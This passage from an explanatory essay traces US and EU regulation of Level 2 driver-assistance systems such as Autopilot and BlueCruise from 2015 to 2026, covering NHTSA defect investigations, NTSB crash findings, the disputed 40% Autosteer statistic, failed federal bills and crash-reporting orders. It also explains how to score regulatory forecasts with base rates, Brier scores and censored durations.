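# What a decade of driver-assistance regulation teaches about forecasting AI oversight

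## How driver assistance is regulated and how a forecast about it can be scored

Driver assistance systems do part of the driving while a person stays in charge of the car. The most contested kind steers and controls speed at the same time. Carmakers began selling it in the mid-2010s, under names such as Tesla's Autopilot and, later, Ford's BlueCruise, and regulators have had to decide ever since what to do about drivers who stop watching the road. Their investigations, recalls and rules are all dated, as are many of the predictions about them, so anyone can check how well outsiders foresaw official action. The record may also help people forecast the oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them.

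### What the system does and what the driver must do

SAE International, a professional body of engineers, publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also uses it in its documents. A Level 2 system, also called partial automation, usually combines two older features: adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front, and lane centring. The driver must still watch the road constantly, spot hazards, and take over when the automation fails.

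Ford's BlueCruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column tracks their head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for more than five seconds, the car gives an audible or visual alert. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the car also checks for steering-wheel torque. These checks, called driver monitoring, matter because the driver must handle situations the automation can't. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is traveling above 65 mph, because road signs and overpasses would otherwise trigger false braking. In the owner's manual, Ford tells drivers, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

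A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions and hands control back to the human when those conditions end. A Level 4 system does all the driving within a set area, with no human watching. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reports that Level 4 is found mostly in taxi services in cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles, and that no Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere, is on sale.

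Who is responsible for a crash depends on whether the car was assisting a driver or driving itself. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* that the operator and the developer bear total responsibility at Level 4, because there is no driver to share it. He thinks Level 3 is the hardest case for policymakers, because either the driver or the developer could be at fault. At Level 2, the person behind the wheel is still the driver, however much of the steering the software does.

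A manufacturer's design can still contribute to a crash when the driver is responsible for paying attention. In February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode struck a stationary Honda at about 75 mph in San Antonio and killed the Honda's driver. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation, and that the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed. Eight days later, another fatal crash occurred in Philadelphia. The NTSB listed a Ford design choice, the poor integration of speed management with the automation, among its contributing causes. Much of the regulatory argument over Level 2 is about whether a design that lets drivers' attention lapse is itself defective, even if every driver has agreed to pay attention.

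### Who regulates what

In the United States, no official approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, which is called self-certification. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars the sale of any vehicle that fails a federal safety standard or lacks a certificate of compliance. Under a companion section, the manufacturer certifies a car by fixing a permanent label to it, and may not do so if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the label is false. NHTSA writes the standards and later checks some vehicles by buying them from dealers and testing them, as its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains.

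The standards cover things like brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, but none specifically covers Level 2 automation. A Level 2 car has the usual steering wheel and pedals, so it meets the existing standards, and its maker can lawfully sell it without any federal test of how well it steers itself or monitors its driver.

NHTSA can take decades to issue a new standard. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) cites electric-vehicle safety, on which NHTSA first sought comment in 1991, proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010. The Center does not consider this a failure. It argues that Congress gave NHTSA the power to pursue defects specifically so that officials could deal with technology too new for a standard. Critics reply that this power works only once the cars are on the road, and the NTSB now lists insufficient federal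 oversight of partial automation among the safety issues in the two Ford crashes. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed twelve NHTSA rulemakings on vehicle automation, of which NHTSA had finished one. Eleven concern driverless or near-driverless vehicles, and only a planned rule on crash reporting covers Level 2. Federal regulation of driver assistance has therefore consisted mostly of defect investigations and recalls.

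The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent board that chooses which crashes to investigate, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations it cannot enforce. After the two Ford crashes, it issued six new recommendations to the transport department, NHTSA and Ford. One asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in every new car with partial automation, which NHTSA can decline to do.

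States license drivers, make and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set the rules on insurance liability. Federal law limits their power to set vehicle safety standards. But states can police misleading advertising, so they can challenge what a maker calls its driver-assistance system and what it promises buyers.

In Europe, unlike in the United States, an authority must verify that a vehicle meets the applicable rules before the maker may market it, a process called type approval. The European Transport Safety Council's table *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists European Union rules that have covered lane-keeping systems since 2017 and lane-change assistance since 2018, and a broader regulation for systems that help the driver control the car, which has applied since 2025. The entry for the United States is "None". Forecasts about Europe will therefore often concern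 what a rule will permit and from what date, while forecasts about the United States usually concern what officials will do about cars that people already drive.

### How a defect case proceeds

Most American cases begin with complaints. NHTSA receives more than 6,000 a month from the public, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), on top of the death, injury and warranty data that manufacturers must file. Staff decide whether to open a case by weighing how often a hazard occurs against how badly it could hurt someone and whether a driver would notice it coming; no set number of complaints triggers one. A hazard that gives no warning and could kill gets at least a middle rating, even at the lowest frequency. Anyone may also petition the agency to investigate. At this point NHTSA often talks to the manufacturer, which frequently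 settles the matter. In 2019 it oversaw 966 recalls but needed only 88 formal investigations.

A formal case normally opens with a preliminary evaluation. The investigator publishes a summary of the alleged defect and sends the maker a letter demanding technical data and records of similar incidents, which the maker must answer. The U.S. Code allows the agency to require reports and sworn answers "by general or special order", to subpoena witnesses and records, to inspect premises, and to impound a crashed vehicle for up to 72 hours. The 2020 text of the Code set the penalty for refusal at up to $21,000 per violation per day, with a ceiling of $105 million for a related series of violations. These powers let the agency obtain information, but they don't let it require a change to the car.

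If questions remain, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, with vehicle tests, surveys and sometimes requests for data from competing makers. The upgrade is a sign that officials take the problem seriously, but it gives them no new legal power. If the evidence then points to a safety defect and the maker still won't act, a panel of agency experts reviews the file, and NHTSA may send a recall request letter. NHTSA says it can base this request on work from either stage, though the engineering analysis usually comes first and accounts of the process often treat it as a precondition.

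The letter is only a request. To force a recall, officials must follow the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. They must make an initial decision that a defect exists, publish it, give the maker and any other interested person a chance to argue against it, and then make a final decision. They can order the maker to notify owners and fix the defect only after that final decision. The Justice Department can go to court to enforce a recall.

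Cases seldom get that far. The law requires manufacturers to report a safety defect themselves within five working days of when they knew or should have known about it, and most investigations that find a problem end when the manufacturer files such a report. NHTSA calls the result an "influenced recall", and the manufacturer has the same obligations as in any other recall. It must notify owners within 60 days and provide a free remedy, which for software may be an over-the-air update. Owners do not have to accept the repair.

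When NHTSA doubts that a recall covered enough vehicles or fixed the fault, it can open a recall query, a new investigation with the same powers to demand information. The query may push the manufacturer into a second recall. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes a case that followed the usual course. In 2018, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Ford pickup tailgates that could open while the truck was moving. It closed the evaluation after a 2019 recall, then opened a recall query in 2021 to check whether the remedy was adequate. It conducted no engineering analysis and issued no order in the case.

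NHTSA sets itself time limits for these stages and has lengthened them. The auditors measured it against targets of 120 days for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query and 365 days for an engineering analysis, and it mostly missed them. The targets are now eight months for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query and 18 months for an engineering analysis. A preliminary evaluation that closes after 200 days would miss the old target but meet the new one, so whether an investigation is "overdue" depends on which target is used.

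### How to score a prediction

To be scored, a prediction needs a known date when it was made, a deadline, and a rule for deciding whether it came true. "Regulators will crack down on Autopilot" can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline or definition of "crack down". A forecaster could instead write on 1 January 2027 that by 31 December 2027 a manufacturer will file a safety recall report for a Level 2 system that NHTSA is then investigating. NHTSA's public database would show whether the prediction came true.

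The wording of a forecast can affect its score more than the forecaster's insight does. A forecast that NHTSA will *order* a recall will almost always be wrong, even when the agency's pressure leads to a recall of millions of cars, because the maker will have filed voluntarily. Predicting only that a recall will happen would be correct in the same circumstances. A software update that the maker sends out without filing a report does not count as a recall, even if it removes the hazard.

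A sensible forecast starts from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose the question is whether NHTSA will upgrade a new preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and 4 engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, which suggests a rate of roughly 4 in 17, or 24%. The figures for 2015 to 2017 were 18 and 5, or 28%. These rates are crude because the analyses opened in a given year may stem from evaluations of earlier years, and because the cases include rusting frames and faulty seat belts, which may not be comparable to software cases. They are still a better starting point than a hunch, and the forecaster can then raise or lower the estimate based on the facts of the case, such as a run of deaths.

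To grade forecasts that carry probabilities, forecasters commonly use the Brier score. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For *N* forecasts the score is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Take a forecaster who gives a recall an 80% chance:

- The recall happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
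- No recall happens: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The formula penalizes confident errors far more than cautious ones. It also rewards honesty, because if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Scoring below that often doesn't take skill. If 24% of evaluations move up, someone who says 24% every time scores about 0.18 without knowing anything about individual cases, so a forecaster on that question has to score below 0.18 to add anything.

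Delays need similar care because some cases are still open when they are counted. Statisticians call this right-censoring, meaning that we know how long a case has lasted so far but not how long it will last in total. For example, five investigations might open on the same day, with three closing after 100, 200 and 300 days and two still open at day 900. Averaging only the closed cases gives 200 days, which is far too low because it leaves out the slowest cases. Treating the open cases as if they had closed on day 900 gives an average of 480 days, which is only a minimum. The median is already certain to be 300 days, because both open cases have lasted longer than that.

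Real cases open on different dates, and a case that opened 50 days ago provides no evidence about what happens on day 300. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each case as able to close only while it is under observation, and uses those counts to estimate the share still open after any given time. The problem is substantial for NHTSA's record because 11 of the 27 investigations in the auditors' 2018–2019 sample were still open when the auditors calculated their averages.

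A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't be marked wrong until the deadline passes. Anyone who scores only settled forecasts will therefore count the early successes and leave out the forecasts that will fail later.

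## 2015 to 2020: the first deaths, voluntary guidance and a federal bill that failed

Tesla announced Autopilot on 14 October 2015 and sent it to Model S owners as a software update. Mercedes, Audi and Volvo already sold cars that could hold their lane, but *Tesla's autopilot lets cars drive, change lanes themselves* (Durbin, 2015) reported that Tesla had gone further with a car that could also change lanes by itself. No regulator had to approve the update. California required permits for testing autonomous cars, and by mid-2016 it had approved 111 of them, but its rules did not cover Autopilot. *Fatal Tesla crash exposes lack of regulation over autopilot technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reported that state officials did not consider Autopilot autonomous because it could not drive without "active physical control or monitoring" by a human.

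### What people expected of regulators

Federal officials mostly wanted to help the technology advance. Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, said he wanted to "ease some of the regulatory restraints" on it, and his department planned to invest $4 billion in driverless cars over ten years. In early 2016 NHTSA intended to publish national guidelines within six months. The Lincoln Daily News reported that NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, told a Detroit conference that June he would accept technology "two times" better than conventional cars at preventing collisions.

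Some outsiders thought a death could reverse this. In *This Could Be The Biggest Hurdle For Driverless Cars*, published on 15 February 2016, Tillemann and McCormick (2016) listed ways policy might hold the industry back. They considered a public backlash after a developer's mistake "perhaps the most likely". They wrote that a deadly crash in a partially autonomous Tesla could turn public opinion, and that a few crashes might lead to "reactionary policies". They named the event and the response to look for, but gave no probability or deadline.

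On 30 June 2016, someone at the National Press Club asked Christopher Hart, then chair of the NTSB, whether the first fatal crash might end the effort to develop self-driving cars. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he replied, "There will be fatal crashes, that's for sure." A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had died seven weeks earlier, and Tesla disclosed the death the day Hart spoke.

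### The Williston crash

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, 40, was driving his Model S across Florida after finishing a job in Cedar Key. Near Williston, on US Highway 27A, an oncoming truck turned left across his lanes. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit, and its roof sheared off as it passed underneath. The car then went through a culvert and two fences, broke a utility pole and stopped in a front yard. Brown died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

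The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from data that Tesla retrieved from the car. Autopilot was active for 37 of the 41 minutes, during which the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. He once went nearly six minutes without the car detecting them. The display showed a warning to hold the wheel seven times, and a chime followed six of those warnings, but he always responded before the second, louder chime. His last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and neither he nor the car braked.

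NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. Investigators could not establish why he didn't react. The car's emergency braking could not make up for his inattention because it was built to prevent rear-end collisions. The camera and the radar had to agree before the car would brake. The camera's software recognized vehicles by their rear ends, and the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The side of a trailer crossing the road matched neither pattern.

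Tesla's manual said to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. Highway 27A has junctions and private driveways. The software took the type of road into account when setting the maximum speed, which would have been 90 mph on this one, but it worked on any type of road where it could detect lane markings.

Brown's death was the first that American officials tied to Autopilot, but it may not have been the first anywhere. Safety Research & Strategies' *Autonomous Vehicles* cites a Chinese government news channel's report that a 23-year-old man died in January 2016 when his Model S, driving on Autopilot, hit a road-sweeper south of Beijing.

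NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE16-007, on 28 June 2016, 52 days after the Williston crash. The NTSB learned of the crash from the evaluation and began its own inquiry. Fortune (2016) reported that in July Rosekind declined to discuss the case but said that no single incident would derail the technology. He also told an audience in Detroit that the industry "cannot wait for perfect". The Truth About Cars (2016) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted a news report of Rosekind's remarks.

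Safety advocates objected that they wanted a minimum standard before companies sold such systems, not perfection. In a July letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2016), a consumer group, said Brown died because NHTSA had failed to issue a standard for self-driving controls and had let Tesla test the system on customers. Consumer Reports called for a moratorium on Autopilot. Tesla replied that it based its decisions on "real-world data, not speculation by media". Musk told a journalist that Autopilot would have saved about half a million lives a year worldwide if every car had it.

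### The guidance of September 2016

While the Williston case was open, NHTSA published two documents on automated cars. The first was an enforcement bulletin on how defect law applies to automated technology. NHTSA had proposed it on 1 April 2016, five weeks before Brown died, so the crash did not prompt it. The Center for Auto Safety (2016) wrote in support of the proposal on 2 May.

In the final bulletin, NHTSA (2016) asserted that it already had the power to regulate these systems, whether or not a safety standard covered them. It counted software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment, so a dangerous software flaw could require a recall. It also relied on a 1975 appeals court ruling about General Motors wheels, under which a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, including owner abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. A "significant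 number" need not be a large share of the vehicles. NHTSA argued that when engineers know the cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has yet failed on the road.

NHTSA then applied this reasoning to driver assistance, saying that a system may pose an unreasonable risk to safety if it lets the driver give up control but "fails to adequately account for reasonably foreseeable situations" in which an inattentive driver must take over. The Williston crash closely fits this description. The bulletin had no legal force of its own, but the statute and court rulings it relied on did. NHTSA also promised to write rules on automated safety technology "in the future", without giving a date.

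The second document, the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 20 September 2016, was voluntary. Its most far-reaching ideas, according to the law firm Dykema's *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016), were that NHTSA might one day seek powers to approve vehicles before sale and to issue cease-and-desist orders. NHTSA wrote the policy mainly for Levels 3 to 5. It said that many of the same principles should apply to simpler systems but gave no performance guidance specifically for Level 2, the level of Brown's car.

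These documents record some forecasts by officials that can now be checked. According to Consumer Watchdog, Rosekind said in July 2016 that the administration planned to release its proposals that summer. The policy came out two days before the autumn equinox, which is still summer only by the astronomical calendar. Fortune (2016) reported that he said in October that the companies with the best approach to safety would help NHTSA "eventually write binding regulations". He gave no deadline, and the forecast has still not come true for Level 2. A year after the 2016 policy, the Trump administration replaced it with a shorter voluntary document that dealt only with Levels 3 to 5.

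### Why NHTSA closed the case

NHTSA closed PE16-007 on 19 January 2017 without upgrading it to an engineering analysis. The investigation had taken 205 days, against a target of 120. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) reported no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no incident in which either had failed to work as designed.

They reached the finding on emergency braking by comparing Tesla with its competitors, and found that its system was typical for 2016. None of the dozen carmakers and several suppliers they surveyed had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded properly to a vehicle crossing its path.

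Misuse was harder to dismiss, because the investigators concluded that a distraction of more than seven seconds was "uncommon, but foreseeable". Under the bulletin issued four months earlier, that meant there might be a defect. They ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. The company's engineers had anticipated that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and had added warnings. NHTSA accepted that the warnings dealt with the risk.

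It also gave Tesla credit for a software update sent to the whole fleet in September 2016. The update disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if a driver ignored repeated warnings. A driver going faster than 45 mph on the roads Tesla preferred could still keep both hands off the wheel for two minutes before the first alert, or three when following another car. Tesla did not issue the update as a recall, so a forecast of a recall would have been wrong.

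NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect and that it might act later. The form's table of failures shows zero crashes and zero deaths, although the text below it describes how Brown died. A base rate built from such tables could therefore be too low.

### The 40% claim

In the closing report, NHTSA also wrote that the crash rate of Tesla's cars "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the company installed Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot. Musk tweeted the sentence the same day, and Tesla cited the statistic for years.

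The investigator had calculated the number of crashes with airbag deployment per mile driven, before and after installation. The totals were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before and 192 in 235.9 million miles after, or about 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles. NHTSA did not publish these totals, but it disclosed in a footnote that it had counted all miles after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

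Quality Control Systems, a statistics firm in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017 and sued the transport department in June. The government released them in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm's analysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), found that for most of the cars Tesla had not recorded the mileage at which Autosteer was installed, and that NHTSA had treated many of the missing miles as if nobody had driven them.

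| What the mileage records contain | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings before and after, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| A reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
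| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The problem is clearest in the third and fourth rows, where NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer in cars to which it assigned no miles before Autosteer. Removing those 18 alone would cut the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 per million miles. In the second row, the uncounted miles in the gap were 2.6 times the counted miles before installation, and they were concentrated in cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer. Omitting them also made the earlier period look more dangerous than it was.

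Only the first row allows a clean comparison, and there the crash rate *rose* by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had dismissed all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, according to a statement quoted in Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. But the firm had examined the other groups and shown why their mileage could not be used in the calculation.

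The 59% is not a reliable measure of Autosteer's effect either. Quality Control Systems Corp. said it could not vouch for the data, and its own model produced the odd result that cars driven further were less likely to crash. The firm also cited a Highway Loss Data Institute study of insurance records, which found 13% fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to others' property. The evidence did not establish whether Autopilot made driving safer, so it did not support NHTSA's figure.

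NHTSA had distanced itself from the 40% figure before the data came out. In March 2018, after another driver died while using Autopilot, Tesla cited the figure again. On 2 May the agency said it had made only a "cursory comparison" and "did not assess the effectiveness" of the technology, Insurance Journal (2018) reported. NHTSA explained that it had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, since that "could have indicated that further investigation was necessary". By that test, the complete records, if read correctly in January 2017, would have given the agency a reason to keep the case open.

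### The NTSB's different answer

The NTSB reached its conclusions on the Williston crash on 12 September 2017, eight months after NHTSA closed its case. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor, because the design let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

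The two agencies had largely the same facts, but NHTSA was looking for a defect in the car, while the NTSB wanted to establish why the crash happened. NHTSA gave weight to the fact that the systems worked as designed and matched those of competitors, but a system that works as designed can still contribute to a crash. The NTSB concluded that steering-wheel torque was a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked carmakers to stop their systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for, and asked NHTSA to find a way to verify this. It also recommended better monitoring of drivers and mandatory reporting of crashes and miles driven.

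Hart, by then an ordinary member of the board, added that Tesla had introduced automation "because we can", without enough thought for the people using it. He wrote that few owners read the manual, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead them to think they didn't need to pay attention. NHTSA had decided that the name was outside the scope of its investigation.

### The bills in Congress

On 6 September 2017, six days before the NTSB's vote, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. A committee had approved it 54 to 0. Existing law let NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from safety standards. A company would need an exemption for a design such as a car without a steering wheel. The bill would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000. It would also have stopped states from setting their own rules on the design and performance of automated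 cars, and required manufacturers to submit safety assessments to NHTSA. On 4 October the Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, which would have capped exemptions at 80,000.

Both bills were mainly about cars that drive themselves, and neither set a performance standard for systems like Autopilot. Their sponsors wanted to speed up the arrival of driverless cars and give federal officials more information about them, so the bills' passage would have been a poor measure of whether the Williston crash had led to stricter rules.

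The House vote and the easy committee votes made the legislation look likely to pass. But the Senate sponsors, Republican John Thune and Democrat Gary Peters, sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. Dianne Feinstein and several other Democrats refused it. They thought the bill's safety provisions were too weak, objected to overriding the states, and wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people into private arbitration. Five of them set out their objections in a letter on 14 March 2018.

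Four days later, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Thune argued that the death showed the need for laws written for self-driving vehicles. Richard Blumenthal, one of the five, said it showed how far the technology still had to go. Both men were arguing about what the Senate should do, and neither attached a probability or a date to his argument.

The sponsors revised the bill and tried to attach it to larger legislation late in 2018, but failed. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. The Tempe crash probably made the holdouts harder to persuade, but it doesn't explain their opposition, which they had put in writing before the crash.

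### Tempe, Mountain View and Delray Beach

The Tempe vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driverless system, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The employee was watching a video on a phone.

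Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days later, faster than any federal body acted on any of these crashes. In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. It said that Uber's weak safety management, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk contributed to the crash. It also criticized NHTSA for leaving safety assessments voluntary and not evaluating the ones it received, and recommended making them mandatory. One board member, Jennifer Homendy, accused NHTSA of putting technological progress ahead of saving lives.

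Five days after Herzberg's death, Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California. His Tesla Model X was on Autopilot when it steered out of its lane into the paved area between the highway and an exit, sped up because it no longer detected a car ahead, and hit a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang had probably been playing a game on his phone. The impact was worse because an earlier crash had crushed the protective cushion at the end of the barrier and the state had not replaced it.

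This time the NTSB listed the automation first when it gave the probable cause, in February 2020. It found that Autopilot had steered the car into that area because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had been distracted and had relied on it too much. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed. The board complained that Tesla was the only one of the six carmakers sent its 2017 recommendations that had not formally replied. It also criticized NHTSA for a hands-off approach to partial automation, and asked it to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations and foreseeable misuse amounted to an unreasonable risk. In 2016 NHTSA had claimed the power to make such an evaluation.

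The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot in his Tesla Model 3 about ten seconds before a truck crossed the highway in front of him. The car detected no hands on the wheel for nearly eight seconds and went under the trailer at about 69 mph without braking. In early 2020, the NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield, Banner's inattention and a design that permitted that inattention. It also found that NHTSA had contributed to the crash by not developing the method the board asked for in 2017 to verify that such systems stay within the conditions they were designed for.

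### Why there was neither a recall nor a statute

By the end of 2020, NHTSA had sought no recall of Autopilot and had opened no new defect investigation of it since 2017. A lack of legal authority doesn't explain this, because NHTSA had asserted in writing that it could act on software and on foreseeable misuse, and it had considered misuse in the Williston case. But no court had yet applied the 1975 ruling to a driver who stopped watching the road, so officials had reason to worry about losing a contested case.

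The small number of deaths is a better explanation, at least at first. In January 2017 NHTSA had one American death to consider and said it had identified no trend. That reasoning was weaker by March 2019, when a second Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck. NHTSA had also written that a serious enough hazard could justify a recall before anyone was hurt.

How NHTSA judged the system mattered more. If a car is acceptable when it works as designed and matches its competitors, a weakness that every manufacturer shares will never count as a defect, however many crashes it contributes to. The Teslas in all three crashes could pass that test. A human had also made an obvious mistake in each crash, which made it easier to treat the design as secondary.

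Officials of both parties also believed that automation would save lives and that strict rules would delay it. NHTSA closed the Williston case on the last full day of the Obama administration, and the Trump administration left it closed. The inaction began before the change of party in 2017 and continued after it, so that change can't account for it. Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, still defends the American approach as more open to early testing than other countries' systems and credits it with attracting investment. He was NHTSA's acting head at the end of this period and now works for Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company.

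The bill failed in the Senate for different reasons. Congress was considering whether to loosen the rules for driverless cars, and a few senators could block the bill because its sponsors needed unanimous consent. Tillemann and McCormick were right that a Tesla crash would draw attention to the risks. But the federal crackdown they feared had not come by 2020, and the bill would have relaxed more rules than it imposed.

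## 2021 to 2026: compulsory crash reports and their gaps

Until 2021, NHTSA had no reliable way to find out how often cars crashed with driver assistance switched on. Manufacturers filed quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), they had to do so only when someone had alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify cars with Level 2 systems. On 29 June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes in which driver assistance was on within a day of learning about them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. It gave officials, journalists and forecasters a regular count of these crashes, but the count is a poor guide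 to which systems are dangerous.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA used its existing power to demand crash reports, so it needed no new law. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) again cited the 1975 General Motors ruling and stated that a driver's overreliance on the system may create "a foreseeable risk and potential safety defect". Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021) reports that the agency served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services. Individual drivers have no duty to report. A company that reported late, incompletely or untruthfully risked a penalty of up to $22,992 per violation per day, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations.

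A company had to report a Level 2 crash if it happened on a public road in the United States, the system had been on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". Because of the 30-second window, a company still had to report such a crash if the driver switched the system off just before impact.

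The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defined notice broadly, so a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's unverified complaint is enough.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2023) gave companies more time to report less serious crashes, a change the agency had planned since December 2021 (NHTSA, 2021). The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2025) exempts some crashes from reporting and gives companies five days to report any Level 2 crash that is still covered. The table shows how many days a company has to report a Level 2 crash after learning of it.

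| Most serious consequence | From June 2021 | From 15 May 2023 | From 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A cyclist contributes to the crash but no vehicle strikes them | 1 | 1 | No report |
| An air bag deploys | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | 1 | 5 | No report |

Suppose a driver switches off a Level 2 system on a highway and hits a guardrail 12 seconds later. Nobody is hurt and no air bag deploys, but the car needs a tow. The manufacturer learns of the crash on a Friday. The 2021 order required it to report the crash by Saturday and send an update on the tenth day. The 2023 version gave it until Wednesday to report. The version in force since June 2025 doesn't require a report at all. If the driver had switched the system off 40 seconds before the impact, none of the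 three versions would have covered the crash.

In its 2026 report on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB still listed towing as a trigger for Level 2 reports, but the 2025 order applies that trigger only to driverless systems. Comparisons of crash counts from before and after June 2025 need to allow for this change.

### Why the order came in 2021

The NTSB had asked for something similar after the Williston crash. In September 2017 it issued three recommendations on data:

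- H-17-37 asked the transport department to define the data that investigators need to understand an automated system's role in a crash.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for what new cars record, and to make the data readily available to investigators.
- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and to make manufacturers report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with the system on.

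In 2020 the NTSB classed the responses to all three recommendations as unacceptable because neither agency had taken appropriate action. NHTSA issued its order in 2021.

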